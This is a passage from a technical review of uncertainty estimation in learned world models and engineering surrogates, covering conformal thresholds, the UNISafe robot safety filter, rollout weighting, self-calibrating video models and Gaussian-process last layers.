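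A robot that starts in an odd pose may soon be running normally, so falling disagreement can reflect a real recovery rather than an attractor. To tell them apart, one can encode the simulator's image at each step and compare it with the model's predicted latent state. If the prediction moves closer to the training data but further from the encoded image, an attractor is pulling it toward the wrong state. If it moves closer to both, the falling disagreement is correct.

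Changing the training data would test this explanation for the high predicted rewards. If most recordings showed a robot falling over, the familiar states would have low rewards, and an attractor should make the model underestimate the reward of a robot that starts by running well. If the model still overestimated that reward, something other than an attractor would have to explain the high predictions.

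## Deciding when to reject a forecast

A controller that can reject a forecast needs a limit above which the spread is too large. The spread alone does not determine this limit, because its scale depends on settings such as the dropout rate or the size of an ensemble's random starting weights. The same value can therefore be high for one model and low for another. The highway experiment needed no fixed limit because it added the spread as a penalty to the objective being minimized, but a robot that must either carry out an action or stop does need one.

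### Setting a threshold from familiar cases

Conformal calibration sets the threshold using the model's uncertainty scores on familiar cases that it did not train on. With 99 such cases and an acceptable false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. In general, for N cases and a false-alarm rate of α, it is the ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up.

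If a new case comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in the top five, which happens 5% of the time. This holds whatever the shape of the score distribution, but lower false-alarm rates require more cases. A rate of 1% requires at least 99, and with exactly 99 the threshold is the largest of their scores.

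The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 cases one might have collected. For any one set, the true rate typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points. With 30 cases and a target of 10%, the true rate typically differs from 10% by about five percentage points.

Conformal calibration does not guarantee that a score will detect failures. Random numbers used as the score could also be calibrated to a 5% false-alarm rate, but they would catch only 5% of the dangerous cases. If the members of an ensemble share an error, their disagreement can stay below any threshold set this way.

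The false-alarm rate doesn't show how likely an alarm is to be correct. Suppose one case in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the score flags all of these along with 5% of familiar cases. In 100,000 cases there will be 100 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so only about 2% of alarms will be correct.

### A safety filter for robots

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) used a threshold of this kind in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. Their system, UNISafe, checks every action that a policy or a human operator proposes and replaces those that could lead to trouble.

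UNISafe uses a recurrent state space model trained on fixed recordings, with labels that mark visible failures such as a fallen block. A separate ensemble of five or ten small networks predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. Each network outputs a mean and a variance. Their disagreement, u, is a version of mutual information based on Rényi entropy, a variant of entropy that gives an exact formula for bell curves. For two members with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance Δ apart, it is

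u = −log[(1 + exp(−Δ²/4σ²)) / 2].

With Δ = 2, this gives 0.38 if σ is 1 and 0.12 if σ is 2. The same gap between the means gives a smaller value when both members predict noisier outcomes.

Successive steps of one recording resemble each other, so they don't meet the assumption behind conformal calibration. Seo and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole trajectories. For each held-out trajectory, they find the level of disagreement that only 5% of its steps exceed, then apply conformal calibration to these values to set the threshold, ε. For a new trajectory of a familiar kind, there is at least a 95% chance that at least 95% of the steps stay below ε. Using each trajectory's largest disagreement would have prevented more false alarms, but noise raised that threshold so much that it missed too many unfamiliar steps.

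An alarm at the moment the model fails may come too late. A car three metres from a wall that needs five metres to brake has not crashed yet, but no action can save it. UNISafe deals with this by calculating a safety value V for each state:

V(state) = min{margin now, V of the next state under the best action}.

The margin is negative if the state is a known failure or if u exceeds ε, so the method treats an unpredictable step like a known failure. V is negative wherever the robot can no longer avoid reaching a failure or an unpredictable step. When a proposed action leads to a state whose V is too low, the filter replaces it with the safest action it has learned. A later safeguard stops the robot if even that action has a disagreement above ε.

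Seo and colleagues first tested several scores on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The 1,000 training trajectories never entered the forbidden area, so the filter had to infer the danger from uncertainty alone. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of safe states that the filter recognised as safe and the share of unsafe states that it recognised as unsafe.

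| Score | Balanced accuracy | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy-based disagreement (UNISafe) | 0.94 | 97% |
| Variance of the members' means | 0.93 | 94% |
| Largest noise estimate | 0.83 | 79% |
| Probability density of state and action | 0.93 | 77% |
| Probability density of state alone | 0.78 | 64% |

All five thresholds came from the same held-out recordings, so the differences in performance come from how well each score detects danger. The score based only on state density did worst because the world model, given an unfamiliar action, often predicted a familiar-looking state. In one example, the predicted car entered a forbidden area and then jumped to a safe place. The same tendency may explain why disagreement can fade over a long rollout. UNISafe's score also depends on the action, so it can respond to the step that caused the jump.

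The filter's accuracy also depended on the calibrated threshold. Raising the threshold by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states classified as safe from 5% to 56%. Lowering it by 0.3 reduced the share of safe states classified as safe from 93% to 85%.

In a second experiment, the car had to avoid a round obstacle. The recordings combined 1,000 safe trajectories with varying numbers of random ones, some of which hit the obstacle. With ten random trajectories, UNISafe had a balanced accuracy of 0.93, compared with 0.79 for a filter that used only the labelled failures. With 500, both reached 0.97. The uncertainty signal was therefore most useful when the recordings contained few failures.

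This experiment also showed a drawback of treating everything unfamiliar as a failure. The car could safely escape the obstacle by leaving the mapped area, but the data contained no examples of this. To stop the filter from blocking a good escape, Seo and colleagues had to use the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty rule outside that area.

In the next, harder task, a simulated robot arm guided by camera images had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives results from 1,000 random starts.

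| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Labelled failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with variance of means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The version that used the variance of the members' means had the fewest failures, but it often kept the robot from finishing. Failure rate alone is a poor way to choose between filters, because a filter that never let the arm move would have no failures. UNISafe replaced 38% of actions even though its threshold allowed only a small share of false alarms. The calibration covers disagreement on familiar trajectories, but the filter also reacts to labelled failures and to danger several steps ahead.

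The filter reduced failures even for a policy trained with disagreement subtracted from its reward. That policy failed in 63% of runs on this task without UNISafe and in 26% with it, although 33% of the runs with UNISafe ran out of time.

Finally, the researchers tried the filter on a real arm playing Jenga, the game of removing blocks from a tower. They trained the model on 720 trajectories, 90 of them failures, and replayed 50 sequences of actions that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe, compared with 82% with the filter that relied only on labelled failures. This is strong evidence that uncertainty can prevent real accidents, at least for a tower whose blocks always start in nearly the same arrangement. The test provides less evidence about false alarms, because every replayed sequence had toppled the tower, and the researchers set the threshold using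 just 30 trajectories.

Seo and colleagues don't claim that the whole system is safe. The filter learns approximate safety values inside an imperfect model, and a forecast can be wrong even when the disagreement is low.

### Discarding or down-weighting rollouts

A cruder rule for rejecting forecasts may be good enough during training. A false alarm then only wastes a predicted rollout, which the model can quickly replace, whereas a false alarm on a robot interrupts its work.

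Liu and colleagues compare each step of a rollout with what is normal at that depth. Five small networks predict the next observation in compressed form, and the variance of their predictions is the step's score. The method keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the scores at each depth. It flags a step whose score is more than two standard deviations above the mean for its depth, and drops the rollout if at least 25% of its steps are flagged. A single limit for all steps gave worse results. Disagreement usually rose with depth in these tasks, so a single limit would have penalised late steps just for being late.

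The rule compares each step with a running mean. If the model became equally unreliable everywhere, that mean would rise too, and after a while the method would flag about as few steps as before. A conformal threshold set from held-out data would stay fixed, so it would flag more steps.

On a simulated highway, policies trained with the method drove 502 metres on average, compared with 391 for DreamerV3, which the method extends. They scored worse on crash intensity (3,064 against 2,449), perhaps partly because they drove farther, since crash intensity per metre was nearly equal. On six robot-control tasks the average score rose from 457 to 608, and on five Atari games the method did best on four. Liu and colleagues had picked control tasks and games where DreamerV3 was weak. The method also rewards the policy for exploring states with high disagreement, so these results don't measure the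 effect of the filter alone. In a separate highway test, filtering without the exploration reward still beat DreamerV3.

A gentler alternative keeps every predicted step but lets uncertain ones count for less. Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues (2026), in *WIMLE*, give each step the weight

w = 1/(σ + 1),

where σ is the standard deviation of the predictions across seven models and several latent samples from each. A step with σ = 0 counts fully, one with σ = 1 counts half and one with σ = 3 counts a quarter. Real recorded steps always have a weight of 1. This removes the threshold, but the choice of scale remains, because measuring the state in different units would change σ and therefore the weights.

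The weight combines disagreement between models with randomness within each model. Aghabozorgi and colleagues defend this with a standard result from statistics. Weighting each of several noisy observations by 1/σ² gives the most precise unbiased linear estimate of a quantity, whatever the source of the noise. Their own formula weights a step with σ = 1 only twice as heavily as one with σ = 3, whereas 1/σ² would weight it nine times as heavily. The result also assumes that errors average out to zero, so it doesn't apply to a model that is consistently too optimistic.

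The models learn several possible outcomes through implicit maximum likelihood estimation. For each recorded step, a model makes several predictions from different latent samples, and training improves only the one closest to the real outcome. This avoids blurred averages but can make the model predict rare outcomes too often. The model would then overstate the randomness, and such steps would get too little weight.

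WIMLE nevertheless performed well on 40 simulated control tasks. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a human-shaped robot, it solved 8 of 14, while the two strongest competitors solved 4 and 5. The clearest evidence for the weights comes from a running task, where setting every weight to 1 slowed learning and at first made WIMLE perform worse than the same method without a predictive model. With the weights, longer rollouts helped up to six steps, and eight steps did no serious harm. No version based the weights on disagreement alone, so the experiment does not show whether they should also account for randomness.

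### Training a video model to predict its own accuracy

Ensembles and repeated sampling take a lot of compute for large video models, so some researchers instead train a single model to estimate how accurate its own output is. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, C3, for models that predict video of a robot from its planned actions.

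The video model is a diffusion model that works on compressed frames. C3 adds a probe, a smaller network that reads features from the model's second-to-last layer. For each small part of each frame, the probe outputs a probability that the error is below a chosen limit. During training, comparing the generated video with the real one shows whether the error was below the limit, and the probe learns by minimising the Brier score or another proper scoring rule.

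This output is easier to act on than a variance because it has a fixed meaning. Someone still has to decide how large an error is acceptable. One version of C3 takes that limit as an input, so the user can change it without retraining. Training the probe doesn't alter the video model, and picture quality stayed about the same.

Mei and colleagues trained C3 on Bridge and DROID, two large collections of robot recordings. On DROID's test recordings, the expected calibration error was 0.07, and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any group of predictions was 0.17. C3's probe was somewhat underconfident when the allowed error was very small. It assigned low confidence to several invented details, such as a carrot that appeared in the robot's gripper.

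Although calibration was good, confidence did not follow the errors closely. On Bridge, the correlation between confidence and error was −0.37 for the version with one fixed limit and −0.17 for the version with an adjustable limit, where −1 would be ideal. The paper also compares C3 with a baseline it calls an ensemble, which is really latent sampling because it generates several videos with one model and measures their variance. That variance had a correlation of 0.42 with the error, while C3's confidence had a correlation of −0.36. Sampling therefore ranked the errors slightly better, but C3 needs only one video.

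The researchers then tested C3 on a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. They changed the background, the lighting, the amount of clutter, the target object or the gripper's appearance, and recorded ten trajectories for each change. The expected calibration error was 0.10, slightly worse than under normal conditions. In the published examples, low confidence appeared where the model had invented details or recoloured the scene to look like its training data.

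It is unclear why this should work. According to the theory behind C3, the probe is calibrated if training finds the best solution, but Mei and colleagues acknowledge that this holds only for data like the training data. On an unfamiliar input, the probe's output is an extrapolation, as a learned noise estimate would be.

The best explanation may be that new conditions cause the same kinds of error that the video model makes on familiar recordings, especially where the gripper touches an object or hides part of the scene. If a strange background produces internal features similar to those that accompany these errors, the probe can detect them. It would fail if a new situation produced features that normally accompany accurate forecasts.

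The kitchen tests mostly changed how things looked, and the objects attached to the gripper were too light to affect its motion noticeably. A harder test would replace a familiar cup with an identical-looking one that is much heavier. The first image would not show the extra weight, so the probe would have no basis for flagging the forecast of the lift, which would be wrong. An ensemble would have the same problem, since all its members would receive the same image. The study also reports no detection score for unfamiliar scenes, so its evidence concerns calibration under moderate changes.

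### Measuring distance to the training data

Unlike the signals described so far, a Gaussian process compares a new input directly with the training data, and its uncertainty grows with the input's distance from that data. Developers can replace a neural network's last layer with a Gaussian process that works on the network's internal features.

Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, tested this design in networks that replace slow engineering simulations. Their covariance function for two sets of features at distance r is

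k(r) = (1 + √5 r + 5r²/3) · exp(−√5 r),

with distances scaled separately for each feature. Suppose the process knows the exact value at a single reference point and has a variance of 1 where it knows nothing. Its variance at distance r is then 1 − k(r)², which is 0 at the point itself, 0.31 at r = 0.5, 0.73 at r = 1 and more than 0.99 at r = 3. Beyond that it hardly changes, so a very strange input looks no more uncertain than a fairly strange one.

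The distance depends on the network's features. If the network gives an estate car the same features as a familiar saloon, the distance is zero and there is no warning. This can happen because training on the original task does not require the network to preserve differences that did not matter in the training data. Last-layer ensembles have the same weakness.

The full method also learns to estimate the remaining error, much like the noise estimate of an ensemble member. The simulations are deterministic, so this estimate represents what the network fails to reproduce.

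### Comparing the signals on engineering simulations

Tangsali and colleagues compared three methods: the Gaussian process, dropout with rates learned during training, and a five-member ensemble. All three used the same type of network to predict the pressure and friction of airflow on a car's surface from the car's shape. The training set contained only fastbacks, whose roof slopes down to the tail. The test set had 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks, which have a separate boot, and 100 estates, whose roof runs to the back.

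The error ranking figures are rank correlations between uncertainty and error across the points on a car. A detection score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Coverage is the share of true values inside the 95% intervals, shown before and after rescaling the uncertainty using 100 other fastbacks.

| Test | Gaussian process | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error ranking, fastbacks | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
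| Detecting notchbacks | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Detecting estates | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Coverage before rescaling, fastbacks | 90% | 51% | 68% |
| Coverage after rescaling, fastbacks | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Coverage after rescaling, estates | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Networks to train | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes per forecast | 1 | 20 | 5 |

The Gaussian process was best at locating errors and needed the least computation per forecast. The ensemble was clearly best at recognising estates, and its rescaled intervals were the most reliable on them, but it took five times as much computation to train. Dropout's intervals contained only half of the true values before rescaling, but one scale factor per predicted quantity corrected this for fastbacks. No method could tell notchbacks from fastbacks, but this did little harm because the errors on notchbacks were only 4% to 5% larger.

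The Gaussian process succeeded here mostly because of its learned error estimate. The distance component made up only about a tenth of its total standard deviation and, used alone, scored 0.61 for error ranking and 0.68 for detecting estates.

Distance was more useful in a second study, on airflow around wings. The models trained on angles between about −2.5 and 12.5 degrees, then predicted the flow at angles just outside that range. The distance part alone detected these cases with a score of 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the full Gaussian process and 0.77 for dropout. The study did not include an ensemble. Distance may have been more useful here because an angle outside the training range is easier to represent as a distance than a new body shape is.

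Detecting that a case was unfamiliar did not keep the intervals reliable. After calibration on familiar angles, the Gaussian process's typical error at the new angles was 4.7 times its predicted uncertainty, compared with 2.0 times for dropout. Dropout's ratio was lower partly because its forecasts were already poor at familiar angles, so they had less room to get worse.

In both studies, uncertainty grew more slowly than error. The ensemble's pressure error rose by 35% from fastbacks to estates, while its uncertainty rose by 11%. For the Gaussian process, error rose by 24% and uncertainty by 4%. For dropout, the increases were 18% and 3%. Rescaling can't fix this because it multiplies the uncertainty of familiar and unfamiliar cases by the same factor. An uncertainty threshold that rejects forecasts with errors of a certain size on fastbacks will therefore accept forecasts with larger errors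 on estates.

Small samples also cause mistakes near the threshold. If the samples were independent draws from a normal distribution, a standard deviation estimated from S of them would typically be off by about 1/√(2(S − 1)) of its true value, or 16% for 20 dropout masks and 35% for five networks. Adding masks after training takes only more forward passes, while each additional network has to be trained.

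The threshold should also apply to the quantity the decision depends on. A car designer cares about total drag, which adds up forces over the whole surface. Treating the errors at different points as independent makes them largely cancel, so the drag looks almost certain. Calculating drag separately from each ensemble member's complete forecast accounts for errors that point the same way, and this made the standard deviation for drag 15 to 22 times as large. The same change made dropout's standard deviation only 1.1 times as large. Neither calculation reliably identified the cars with the largest drag errors.
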